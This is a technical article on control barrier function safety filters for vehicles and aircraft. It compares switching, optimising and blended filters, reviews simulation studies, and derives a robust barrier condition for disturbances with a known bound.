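# Robust Control Barrier Function Safety Filters Against Bounded Adversarial Disturbances

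## Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter is a runtime component that checks each command from a vehicle's controller before it reaches the actuators and changes it when needed to keep the vehicle safe. The controller may be a human pilot, a conventional autopilot or a neural network trained in simulation, and the filter works the same way for each. Aerospace engineers also call this run time assurance. Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the vehicle's state that is nonnegative where the vehicle is safe and whose rate of change determines which commands may pass. Robust versions maintain the safety guarantee despite disturbances from wind, model error or an opponent, provided the disturbances stay within a stated bound.

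### Why engineers filter a learned controller

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial led from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes how hard it is to prove the controller itself safe instead. Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of 10⁻⁹, roughly once in a billion flight hours, which is more than any test programme flies. Researchers have formally verified some neural network controllers, but these systems are often too large and complex for a rigorous proof.

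A safety filter makes safety easier to prove because the engineer doesn't have to analyze the network's internals. The engineer has to show that the filter keeps a model of the vehicle inside a certain set of states, whatever commands arrive. The proof therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and it still holds after retraining, which is important when developers retrain the controller every few weeks.

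However, the guarantee now depends on the model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues state that it no longer holds when the real vehicle departs significantly from that model. They also warn against using a filter as a substitute for some confidence in the controller. A filter may keep a policy that constantly steers at the ground from crashing, but the policy still won't accomplish much.

### State, disturbance and safe set

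The state x is the list of numbers that describes the vehicle at one instant: position, velocity, attitude and so on. The control input u is what the filter can choose, drawn from a set U of inputs that the actuators can deliver. The desired command, u_des, is the input that the learned controller or pilot sends before filtering. The disturbance d is any influence on the motion that the filter does not choose, including an opponent's manoeuvre, wind and model error. Together they give the equation of motion

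ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + p(x)d

where the dot means rate of change with time. The term f(x) is what the vehicle does if left alone, g(x) describes how the control input acts on it, and p(x) describes how the disturbance acts on it. The input enters linearly, and this will keep the filter's computation cheap.

Researchers in this field have long included another agent's behaviour in the disturbance d. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) works through adaptive cruise control and treats the car ahead as a disturbance to the car behind. In the same way, d can represent a driver in front who brakes without warning or an enemy pilot who turns in, because the equation does not include intent.

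The failure set contains the states that count as an accident. For a wingman flying at the same altitude as a lead aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues define it as all states in which the two are less than 30 metres apart. The safe set contains the states from which the filter can keep the system out of the failure set under its stated assumptions. Some states are in neither set. For example, a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but it cannot stop in time. The safe set is usually smaller than the region the constraints allow because, as *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) notes, generally no controller can keep a system inside that whole region.

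"Hold inside" has an exact meaning. A set C is forward invariant if a system that starts in C never leaves it:

x(0) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0.

Whether a set is invariant depends on both the vehicle and its control law, so a set that is invariant under one law may not be invariant under another. With no disturbance, the viability kernel is the largest set that some admissible control law can make invariant. Engineers can rarely compute it for a complicated vehicle, so they use a smaller set. The filter then forbids some safe behaviour, which is a form of conservatism.

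### The barrier condition

Let h be a smooth function of the state with h(x) ≥ 0 exactly on the safe set and h(x) = 0 on its boundary, so that h works as a safety margin. Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, if the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point, meaning that the state is never moving outward there.

This theorem is awkward to build a filter on because it constrains the command only at the boundary, which has no volume. A filter that intervened only when h was exactly zero would act too late or change the command abruptly. Earlier researchers extended the rule inward by requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere. This is safe but far too strict, because the margin may never shrink, so a car a kilometre from the wall could not drive towards it.

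Ames and colleagues relaxed the requirement to

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is how fast the margin changes under the command u. With the disturbance set to zero, the chain rule splits it in two, ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, where ∇h is the gradient of h. The first part is the change that happens anyway and the second is what the command contributes. (Papers in the field write these as L_f h and L_g h u.)

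The function α on the right-hand side is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0, and sets how fast the margin h may shrink. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and −α(h) is very negative, so the vehicle may lose margin quickly. The permitted rate of loss falls as the vehicle nears the edge and reaches zero at h = 0, where the condition reduces to Nagumo's. Outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the condition forces the margin to grow. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) stresses this last property because noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of its safe set, and a controller that meets the condition will drive it back.

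The usual choice is linear, α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0; *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses it too. Then ḣ ≥ −γh, which integrates to

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt).

The margin can decay towards zero but cannot reach it in finite time. With γ = 0.1 per second, the vehicle may lose up to about 10% of its remaining margin each second, and with γ = 1 per second, up to about 63%.

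All of this presupposes that some available command satisfies the inequality. That requirement is the definition. A function h is a control barrier function if there is an α such that, at every state in the region of interest,

sup over u ∈ U of [∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

The supremum is the best rate of change that the actuators can achieve. The designer has to check a candidate function against U, because measuring distance to danger does not by itself make it a control barrier function. A barrier that works for one aircraft may fail for a more sluggish one.

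If h passes the test, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the set forward invariant. Conversely, Ames and colleagues show that if the set is closed and bounded, and some control law makes it invariant, then h satisfies the CBF condition on it for some α. The condition therefore excludes no closed and bounded set that a controller could have kept safe. The converse can fail for unbounded sets, and the 2016 paper constructs an invariant one for which no α exists.

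### The smallest change to the command

At each state the barrier condition divides the commands into permitted and forbidden ones. The filter then picks the permitted command nearest to the desired one:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u ∈ U

subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which onboard computers can solve quickly. Ames and colleagues cite controllers of this general form that ran at 200 Hz to 1 kHz on a walking robot and on scale cars.

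With one constraint and no actuator limits, the filter's output has a closed form. Let a = ḣ(x, u_des) + α(h(x)) be the slack in the barrier condition under the desired command, and let b = ∇h·g(x) be the sensitivity of ḣ to the input. If a ≥ 0, the filter leaves the desired command unchanged. If a < 0, it adds −a bᵀ/‖b‖², which points in the direction that increases ḣ most per unit of command and is just large enough to satisfy the condition. A switching filter would instead replace the desired command entirely with a backup controller's command.

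Actuator limits complicate the design of safety filters. In a first cruise-control simulation by Ames and colleagues, a car with a target speed of 22 m/s came up behind one starting at 10 m/s. The barrier kept the gap above 1.8 seconds of travel, but the accelerations exceeded typical comfort limits because the program did not restrict the wheel force. The researchers had to design a second barrier that took the force limits into account. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that if the limits are simply added to the quadratic program, it may have no solution, because the safety constraint requires an input that the actuators cannot supply. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* that the quick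 fixes, clipping the command or relaxing the safety constraint, give up the formal guarantee.

The filter also responds only to the current state, without considering where the trajectory is heading, so a small correction now can lead to a detour later. The barrier condition does not guarantee that the vehicle completes its task either. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises the ways filtered systems can fail while remaining safe: they can settle at an undesired equilibrium, follow an unbounded trajectory, or cycle indefinitely.

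### A closing vehicle

Take two vehicles on a straight line. Their separation is r and their closing speed is v, positive when the gap is shrinking. The filter controls one of them, and u is that vehicle's acceleration away from the other, at most 50 m/s² in either direction. The opponent's acceleration towards it is d. Then

ṙ = −v, v̇ = −u + d

and failure means r < r_min for some minimum separation r_min. Fifty metres per second squared is about 5 g, the strength of the pull-up in the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The resemblance to an F-16 ends there. This is a one-dimensional illustration and not a model of a fighter, which turns to avoid things and cannot brake at 5 g along its flight path.

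Suppose first that the opponent coasts, so d = 0. The natural barrier is the spare distance, h = r − r_min. Its derivative is ḣ = −v, and u does not appear in it. The barrier condition becomes −v ≥ −α(r − r_min), which is either true or false at a given state no matter what the filter commands. It would remain so with unlimited acceleration. The input acts on velocity, velocity acts on distance, and one has to differentiate h twice before u turns up. Engineers say that this h has relative degree two, whereas the basic CBF method needs relative degree one. (The cruise-control barrier above avoided the problem because it already contained the car's speed.)

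The barrier therefore has to include velocity. A common method, which Molnar and colleagues apply to aircraft, adds a multiple of the derivative of h to h. Here the new barrier is r − r_min − v/γ and its derivative is −v + u/γ, so on the boundary the vehicle must brake at u ≥ γv. With γ = 0.5 per second and v = 200 m/s, the required braking is 100 m/s², twice the vehicle's maximum, and the quadratic program has no solution. Lowering γ to 0.25 per second reduces the required braking to exactly 50 m/s², but the vehicle must then stay at least v/γ = 800 metres outside r_min at that speed. Mousavi and colleagues analyse this conflict between safety and actuator limits, and their examples include double integrators (systems in which the input sets acceleration, like this one).

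The vehicle can do better if the barrier comes from its actual stopping distance. Braking at the full 50 m/s², it brings the closing speed to zero in v/50 seconds. The average closing speed meanwhile is v/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2·50) metres. Whatever is left beyond r_min at that moment is the margin:

h = r − r_min − v²/(2·50) for v > 0

and h = r − r_min when the vehicles are already separating. At a closing speed of 200 m/s the stop takes 4 seconds and uses 200²/100 = 400 metres. The vehicle therefore needs 400 metres beyond the minimum separation, half of what the previous barrier demanded. The requirement grows with the square of speed, so 100 m/s needs 100 metres and 300 m/s needs 900.

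To confirm that this is a CBF on the safe set, differentiate it. For v > 0,

ḣ = −v + vu/50 = v(u − 50)/50.

Full braking makes ḣ zero, which satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h) wherever h ≥ 0, so a permitted command always exists. The set cannot be any larger, because a vehicle with h < 0 and v > 0 will break the minimum separation even under full braking. This is the double-integrator example of Hobbs and colleagues in different units, and Ames and colleagues use the same squared-speed term to keep a car in its lane. The 2019 overview generalises this by simulating a chosen evasive manoeuvre from the current state and defining h as the smallest margin along the way.

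Rearranging the barrier condition gives the filter's rule, u ≥ 50(1 − α(h)/v). The table shows the least braking the filter allows at a closing speed of 200 m/s, with α(h) = γh for three values of γ.

| Distance beyond r_min | Margin h | γ = 0.1 per second | γ = 0.5 per second | γ = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 0 m | 50 m/s² | 50 m/s² | 50 m/s² |
| 500 m | 100 m | 47.5 m/s² | 37.5 m/s² | 25 m/s² |
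| 600 m | 200 m | 45 m/s² | 25 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 800 m | 400 m | 40 m/s² | 0 m/s² | no restriction |
| 1,200 m | 800 m | 30 m/s² | no restriction | no restriction |

The safe set is identical in all three columns, but the filter intervenes earlier in some than in others. With γ = 0.1, it requires hard braking at 1,200 metres, three times the distance needed to stop, which a pilot would find unbearable. With γ = 1, it intervenes late and abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same trade-off between a gradual response that begins well inside the set and a sharp one near its edge.

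At the boundary, full braking only holds h at zero, with no braking left to raise it. If the vehicle is already at h = −30 metres and still closing, full braking keeps h at −30 and the vehicle stops 30 metres inside the minimum separation. Ames and colleagues' proof that the system returns to the safe set requires h to meet the CBF condition outside that set too. This h does not, because full braking cannot increase it. When the opponent's acceleration towards the vehicle, d, is included, ḣ = v(u − 50 − d)/50. Any d > 0 at the boundary makes h fall whatever the filter does, so a guarantee against a manoeuvring opponent needs a different barrier, with a worst-case term for d.

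### What an aircraft adds

An aircraft can move in more ways than a point on a line, and the barrier has to include the right ones. Molnar and colleagues simulated a fixed-wing aircraft with seven state variables and three inputs: forward acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate. Their first barrier combined distance and velocity, as in the recipe above. When another aircraft crossed its path, the filtered aircraft sped up, pitched up and passed safely. When they placed a vertical geofence (a boundary in the air that the aircraft must not cross) in front of it, the filter commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in mid-air.

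The problem was that the barrier h did not include roll angle. An aeroplane turns by rolling, but the derivative of h contained no roll rate, so the filter could not use roll to satisfy the safety constraint. A second barrier included the turning rate using backstepping, which penalises the gap between the current turning rate and a safe one. With it, the aircraft turned left to avoid the traffic and then right to fly along the fence. The computed commands still had no formal limits. The researchers tuned the parameters until the inputs stayed within reasonable bounds in simulation, and left guaranteed safety under input limits to future work.

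## Continuous correction compared with switching to a backup controller

The quadratic program changes a command by the least amount that satisfies the barrier condition. Many aircraft systems instead use a switching filter, which passes the desired command while it is safe and otherwise switches to a backup controller. The backup is a simpler control law that engineers know, or assume, will bring the vehicle to a safe condition. For example, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, either leaves the pilot's commands unchanged or rolls the wings level and pulls up.

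Both kinds of filter need the boundary of the safe set. Engineers can compute the set in advance and store a function h that describes it. Alternatively, the filter can simulate the backup controller during operation and count a state as safe if the simulated vehicle avoids failure and reaches a backup set, a region where the backup controller can keep it indefinitely. The backup set may be a standstill for a car, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so engineers use safe loiter circles. Hobbs and colleagues call a stored set explicit and a simulated one implicit. A filter can therefore be precomputed or look-ahead, and either type can switch or optimise, which makes four designs.

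### One control cycle of each design

In the earlier example of the closing vehicle, suppose the other vehicle is coasting. Full braking at 50 m/s² stops the closing vehicle from 200 m/s in 400 metres. Suppose also that the controller commands it to keep coasting and the filter runs ten times a second.

A precomputed switching filter predicts where the desired command would take the vehicle by the next cycle. At 500 metres beyond the minimum, coasting for a tenth of a second uses 20 metres and leaves a margin h of 80 metres, so the filter allows the command. At 410 metres, the predicted margin is −10 metres, so the filter discards the command and brakes fully, which keeps h from falling further.

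A look-ahead switching filter makes the same one-step prediction but has no formula for h, so it simulates full braking from the predicted state. In the 410-metre case, the simulated vehicle starts 390 metres out, needs 400 metres to stop, and ends up 10 metres inside the minimum separation, so the filter brakes. The answer is the same, but simulating a four-second stop takes 40 steps for each real step.

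A precomputed optimising filter solves the quadratic program at the current state. At 500 metres, with α(h) = 0.5h, it brakes at 37.5 m/s², while both switching filters still let the vehicle coast. At 410 metres it brakes at 48.75 m/s², only slightly less than full braking.

A look-ahead optimising filter requires the most computation. It simulates the backup controller from the current state and records points along the trajectory. It also integrates a second equation for how sensitive each point is to a small change in the current state. The filter then calculates how a command issued now would change the margin at each point. It imposes a barrier condition on each of these margins and another on the final state's margin inside the backup set. The quadratic program finds the nearest command that satisfies all of these conditions. The backup controller must be smooth because the filter differentiates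 it.

Because the filter looks ahead, the engineer does not have to compute a large safe set in advance. If the environment changes, the filter only has to update its simulation. However, the vehicle could leave the allowed region between two recorded points, so a strict proof needs tighter constraints at those points. Long predictions are also more sensitive to noise. The backup controller does not have to find a safe trajectory in every cycle, because the filter can follow the last one it verified.

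### Blended filters

A blended filter moves gradually from the desired command to the backup command as the safety margin shrinks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give the mixture as

u = (1 − σ)u_des + σu_b

where u_b is the backup controller's command and σ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. Well inside the safe set σ is 0, and at the edge it is 1. Engineers have tested a blended filter on an F-16, and Hobbs and colleagues mention interpolation of this kind as a way to soften a switching filter.

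Suppose σ for the closing vehicle rises linearly from 0 at a margin of 100 metres to 1 at the boundary. At a margin of 50 metres, the blended filter changes a command to coast into 25 m/s² of braking. This filter needs no gradient and has no solver that can fail, but it also alters commands that were already safe. If the controller commands 45 m/s² of braking at a margin of 50 metres and a speed of 200 m/s, the optimising filter above leaves the command unchanged because 43.75 m/s² is enough, while the blended filter raises it to 47.5 m/s².

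Mixing causes more trouble when the vehicle can move in several directions. If the controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup controller steers right, an equal mixture of the two steers straight at it. Jäger and colleagues list such cancellation and unintended equilibria among the reasons blended filters are hard to certify. A designer who wants a proof for every state may have to bring in the backup controller earlier than necessary.

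### Two comparisons in simulation

Hobbs and colleagues ran all four basic designs on a vehicle modelled as a double integrator, which starts at rest 1.75 units from a wall. Its acceleration is limited to 1 unit in either direction, and the primary controller always commands full acceleration towards the wall. Each filter updates ten times a second.

The two switching filters behaved almost identically, and so did the two optimising filters. The look-ahead filters confined the vehicle to much the same region as the precomputed ones, although they had no formula for its boundary. The optimising filters stayed slightly further from the edge because of α. The tutorial shows only one run of a very simple system, and it compares the interventions in plots and words without measuring them. In this example, the vehicle's behaviour depended on whether the filter switched or optimised. Whether the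 filter was precomputed or looked ahead mostly affected what the engineer had to supply.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tests the same designs on a harder problem. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another from 9.85 kilometres away, with thrust of at most one newton along each axis. Its speed limit falls as it gets closer, to about 4.3 m/s at one kilometre and 0.2 m/s at contact. A second limit caps its speed along each axis at 10 m/s. The primary controller ignored both limits and broke them when it ran without a filter. All four filters kept the spacecraft within both limits.

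The researchers averaged the computation time over 100 simulations and divided by that of the fastest design.

| Design | What the engineer supplies | What the filter computes each cycle | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed switching | Safe set, backup controller | One predicted step | 1.00 |
| Precomputed optimising | Safe set, α | Gradient of h, quadratic program | 3.25 |
| Look-ahead switching | Backup controller, backup set | One predicted step, simulated backup | 11.31 |
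| Look-ahead optimising | Smooth backup controller, backup set, α | Simulated backup, sensitivities, quadratic program | 13.33 |

Simulating the backup controller takes far longer than solving the quadratic program. Among the look-ahead filters, optimising adds only about 18% to the computation time. The simulations covered only five seconds, whereas the spacecraft needs two minutes of full thrust to slow down by 10 m/s. Five seconds was enough because the thrusters can always keep a spacecraft that is at its speed limits from exceeding them, so every state within the limits is already safe. A vehicle without that property would need a longer simulation, which would widen the gap in computation time between precomputing and looking ahead.

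Dunlap and colleagues describe how much each filter intervened but do not measure it. The precomputed switching filter let the spacecraft reach the limits and then held it there. Both optimising filters intervened earlier, and their results looked identical. The look-ahead switching filter alternated rapidly between the two controllers. Looking ahead may not be the cause, because the two switching filters had different backup controllers. The look-ahead filter's backup steered towards a parking orbit around the other spacecraft. The precomputed filter's backup chose the command that held the violated limit at zero margin, which is close to what an optimising filter does at the boundary. This backup gave the precomputed filter its smooth behaviour and perhaps some of its speed.

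### Chattering and infeasibility

Chattering is rapid alternation in a filter's output. It happens in a switching filter because the backup controller moves the vehicle away from the boundary, where the next desired command passes the safety check. That command moves the vehicle back, and the filter switches again. Chattering wears out actuators and is unpleasant for anyone on board. Designers can stop it by latching the filter, so that the backup controller stays in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. The drawback of latching is that the pilot or learned controller loses command for longer.

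Hobbs and colleagues write that optimising filters eliminate chattering. But Jäger and colleagues, in their review of the alternatives, claim that these filters' commands chatter near the boundary because small fluctuations in the state turn the safety constraint on and off. The docking comparison supports Hobbs and colleagues' claim, since neither optimising filter chattered. However, the simulated spacecraft obeyed the same equations as the filters' model, and the paper describes no sensor noise.

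Based on the algebra, both appear to be right under different conditions. With a single constraint, the filter's correction grows from zero as the constraint begins to bind, so it does not jump at the threshold. But the correction can still respond strongly to measurement error. The closing vehicle must brake at 50(1 − γh/v) or harder. With γ = 1 per second, a 10-metre error in h changes this minimum by 2.5 m/s² at a closing speed of 200 m/s, and by 25 m/s² at 20 m/s. If the error changes sign from one cycle to the next, the change in braking does too.

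The more serious weakness of continuous correction is that actuator limits can leave the quadratic program without a solution, whereas a switching filter always has a command to send. Jäger and colleagues name conflicting constraints and robust margins as further causes of infeasibility. They add that when the input does not enter the equations linearly, the program may no longer be convex, and its worst-case solving time becomes hard to bound. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for any cycle in which the solver finds no solution, so a practical optimising filter may still need a switch.

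Switching also needs less computing power. Processors on older aircraft may have little capacity to spare, and Hobbs and colleagues note that such aircraft may do better with a simple rule, such as climbing or turning at a fixed rate. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) presents software for building all four designs. Its switching filters can use an external high-fidelity simulator as the model of the vehicle because they only have to run it forward, while the optimising filters also need the model's derivatives.

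Jäger and colleagues built a switching filter for a wheeled robot that follows a path. They computed safe regions for its backup controllers in advance, so the robot only had to select and combine the relevant ones as it drove. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The worst case, which has to fit into the control period, was 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of that period. The robot's path-tracking model has only two state variables, so these times don't apply to an aircraft.

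Switching also has advantages for pilots and engineers. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots liked Auto GCAS partly because its recovery matched what they had learned to do themselves. A fixed manoeuvre is easy to recognise, and engineers can verify it beforehand. The first ASTM standard for run time assurance on unmanned aircraft was accordingly based on a switching design, and a later edition allowed other filters.

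### A test with racing drivers

Drivers in a race work close to the limit of what the car can do, so a filter that intervenes too early or too strongly should annoy them quickly. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 83 people in a racing simulator. They drove a BMW on a model of the Silverstone circuit against a slower car, and failure meant leaving the track or touching the opponent. A switching filter was assigned to 29 people, an optimising filter to another 29, and no filter to the other 25. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under the assigned condition, then five more without help.

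Both filters used the same neural network, so differences between them came from how they intervened. The network estimated the safety value function, the smallest margin that the car could secure from then on. The researchers trained it for more than three weeks by letting a simulated driver get into dangerous situations. The switching filter replaced the driver's steering, throttle and brake with a learned fallback once the value reached zero. The optimising filter applied the barrier condition in discrete time, choosing the input closest to the driver's that preserved a fixed fraction of the current value over the next time step.

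The optimising filter intervened more often, during 30.3% of the driving time against 19.7% for the switching filter. But it changed the drivers' inputs less, by an average of 0.184 against 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. With the optimising filter, the cars moved more smoothly, and drivers felt more in control and were more satisfied. In the group with the switching filter, drivers' sense of control fell after the filter came on.

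The optimising filter significantly reduced failures compared with driving unaided, but its advantage over the switching filter was not statistically significant. Neither collisions nor lap times differed significantly between any of the groups. The study therefore supports continuous correction because it preserves a human driver's sense of agency, a benefit that does not apply to a learned controller. It gives little reason to think that continuous correction is safer or faster than switching.

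Oh and colleagues decided against training the filter against an adversarial driver, because such a driver could always swerve into a car alongside. A filter that guarded against this would prevent overtaking.

### Small corrections and the mission

An optimising filter, which engineers often call minimally invasive, minimises the change to the command at each moment but not necessarily the effect on the mission. Suppose the closing vehicle is 800 metres beyond the minimum separation at 200 m/s and its nominal command is to coast. A filter that changes nothing for as long as possible lets it coast for two seconds and then brakes at 50 m/s² for four. A planner with a longer horizon could brake at 25 m/s² for eight seconds and stop in the same place. The filter's own objective squares the change in command. Added up over time, that squared change is half as large for the planner, because the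 filter's delay makes harder braking necessary.

The first vehicle arrives two seconds earlier and the second has a gentler ride, so which is better depends on the task. The filter cannot trade off arrival time against ride comfort because its objective contains only the present command.

The smallest correction can also lead to a longer route. For example, a long wall might cross an aircraft's route, with one end a kilometre to the right and the other five kilometres to the left. If the aircraft approaches heading slightly left, the smallest correction removes its motion towards the wall and keeps its motion along it, so the aircraft flies five kilometres to get round instead of one. A look-ahead filter has the same problem because it simulates the backup controller's escape, not the rest of the mission.

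A turn that barely differs from the desired one may still leave the aircraft without the speed it needs a few seconds later. This matters more in a fight, where an opponent can exploit a bad position, than on an empty route. The racing study may show the same problem. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their filter reacts only to immediate threats and does not prepare drivers for what comes next, and its smaller corrections produced no significant gain in lap time. The controller therefore has to do the planning, and its plans should account for the filter's corrections.

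### Training with the filter in place

Developers can train a controller by itself and add the filter afterwards. Because the controller was trained without the filter's corrections, it may output the same unsafe action repeatedly, and the vehicle oscillates at the boundary as the filter overrides each one. This is another source of chattering, and it comes from the controller rather than the filter's mathematics.

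The alternative is to run every action through the filter during training. Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or policy, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that filtering during training need not hurt performance, although many researchers expected it to because the learner never explores beyond the boundary. The theorem compares a policy trained with the filter to the best policy that never fails.

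The safe set is the largest set of states from which some policy avoids failure with certainty, and an action is safe if every possible outcome stays in that set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. A learner behind this filter can therefore behave like any safe policy but can never take an unsafe action. If the trained policy's reward is within a small ε of the best achievable with the filter in place, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy's reward in the original environment.

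The theorem has demanding assumptions: training starts inside the safe set, rewards are bounded, and both the environment and the filter stay the same over time. An opponent who changes tactics as the learner improves would violate the assumption of an unchanging environment. The theorem also requires developers to use the same filter in training and in operation. It covers the reward that the learner eventually reaches, but doesn't limit how long that takes.

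The requirement of a perfect filter is the hardest to meet, and it excludes most of the barrier filters described so far. In the closing-vehicle example, the optimising filter braked at 37.5 m/s² at a margin of 100 metres, although coasting for another cycle was still safe. That intervention was unnecessary by the theorem's definition, and a policy trained behind the filter may miss some reward. A switching filter that knows the exact boundary and intervenes only at the last safe moment meets the requirement. Any filter that guards against a larger disturbance than the vehicle will meet also fails the requirement, because it forbids actions that would have been safe.

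Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of benchmark tasks. In one task the robot drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a walled square. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. A filter that simulated the fallback policy at each step allowed no violations during training. One that relied on a learned value function allowed some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. Policies trained with the filters earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circling task the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because the robot spent less time hitting walls. That filter's ability to prevent all violations depended on the robot being able to stop, since its backup set was a standstill.

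A policy trained with a safety filter should keep the filter after training. During training, an unsafe action earned the same reward as the safe action that replaced it, so the reward did not favor the safe one. Without the filter, the policy may take unsafe actions, such as steering into a wall.

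## Robust barrier functions for disturbances with a known bound

In the examples so far, the other vehicle has coasted. If it accelerates towards the filtered vehicle, the stopping-distance barrier no longer guarantees safety. To fix this, engineers find the worst disturbance within a stated bound at each state and require the barrier condition to hold under that disturbance. If some available command can always meet this requirement, h is a robust CBF.

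### What an ordinary barrier already resists

An unmodified CBF tolerates some disturbances. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) showed in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that this tolerance arises because the barrier condition drives the system back into the safe set, provided that the filter can meet the condition outside it. As the system returns, the size of the violation, −h, shrinks towards zero. It therefore serves as a Lyapunov function, whose existence implies some resistance to disturbances.

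How well a barrier function resists a disturbance depends on how the disturbance behaves near the boundary of the safe set. If the disturbance fades to zero there, the safe set stays invariant. If it is small but persistent, like wind, Xu and colleagues' result guarantees invariance only for a larger set, h ≥ −ε, where ε grows with the disturbance. Two aircraft may therefore come closer than the minimum separation.

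Some researchers accept the larger set and limit its growth, an approach called input-to-state safety (ISSf). *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) argues that insisting on one fixed set may make a controller conservative. Others keep the original set and tighten the barrier condition. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to a 2018 paper by Mrdjan Jankovic, who added a term, based on a bound on the uncertainty, to the barrier condition.

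The meaning of "robust CBF" varies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (Qi, Yang and Xia, 2024) uses the term for a CBF whose invariant set expands with the disturbance, which is the same property as ISSf. The stricter sense, which comes from Jankovic, requires the original set to stay invariant.

### The worst-case condition

With the disturbance included, the rate of change of the margin has three parts:

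ḣ = L_f h + L_g h·u + L_p h·d

Here L_f h is short for ∇h·f(x), and the other two terms follow the same pattern. The new term, L_p h, describes how strongly each component of the disturbance changes the margin.

The disturbance d is unknown when the filter computes u, so Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, require a single command that satisfies the barrier condition for every admissible d. This requirement imposes infinitely many constraints, but they differ only in the term L_p h·d, so a command that satisfies the condition for the smallest value of that term satisfies all of them.

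Suppose that the disturbance has norm at most d̄. The term is smallest when d has its full length and points directly against L_p h, and its value is then −‖L_p h‖d̄. The robust condition is

L_f h + L_g h·u − ‖L_p h‖d̄ ≥ −α(h).

A function h is a robust CBF if there is an α such that, at every state in the safe set, some u in U satisfies this inequality.

Sometimes engineers know a separate limit for each component of the disturbance, |d_i| ≤ d̄_i, such as one for headwind and another for updraught. These limits form a box. In the worst case every component sits at its limit with the harmful sign, which gives

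L_f h + L_g h·u − Σ_i |(L_p h)_i| d̄_i ≥ −α(h).

If L_p h = (3, 4), a norm bound of 1 subtracts 5 from the left side, while a box with limits of 1 subtracts 7. The box subtracts more because its corners are disturbances of length √2, which the norm bound excludes.

The filter's program stays quadratic in both cases because the subtracted term does not contain u. At the current state, the term is a constant, so the constraint is still linear in u, and the objective has not changed. With one constraint and no actuator limits, the closed-form correction still applies once ‖L_p h‖d̄ is subtracted from the slack a.

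This saving is important for a fleet of robots. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019) describes the Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots outside researchers can operate remotely. The system may have to command 40 robots 60 times a second, and earlier robust formulations were too slow for this because they required solving a nonlinear program at each step.

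### Why the safe set stays invariant

Suppose that the filter's command satisfies the robust condition and the state reaches the boundary, where h = 0. For any disturbance within the bound,

ḣ = L_f h + L_g h·u + L_p h·d ≥ L_f h + L_g h·u − ‖L_p h‖d̄ ≥ −α(0) = 0.

The state is therefore never moving outward at the boundary, and by Nagumo's theorem it cannot leave the set. The proof also requires two technical conditions: the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary, and the command must vary regularly enough with the state for the equation of motion to have a well-defined solution. Xu and colleagues prove that the second condition holds for an ordinary barrier program without actuator limits, provided that L_g h is never zero and the functions involved are sufficiently smooth. *Collision Free Navigation with Interacting, Non-Communicating Obstacles* (2020) states a similar result for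 Jankovic's robust program.

Inside the set, the same inequalities give ḣ ≥ −α(h). With α(h) = γh, the margin still satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) for any disturbance within the bound.

The proof assumes a bound on the disturbance's size but not a particular pattern, so the same inequality can cover both wind gusts and a hostile pilot's actions. The disturbance can reverse direction suddenly or depend on the vehicle's state. An opponent could even choose the disturbance after seeing the filter's command, because the command satisfies the condition for every disturbance within the bound.

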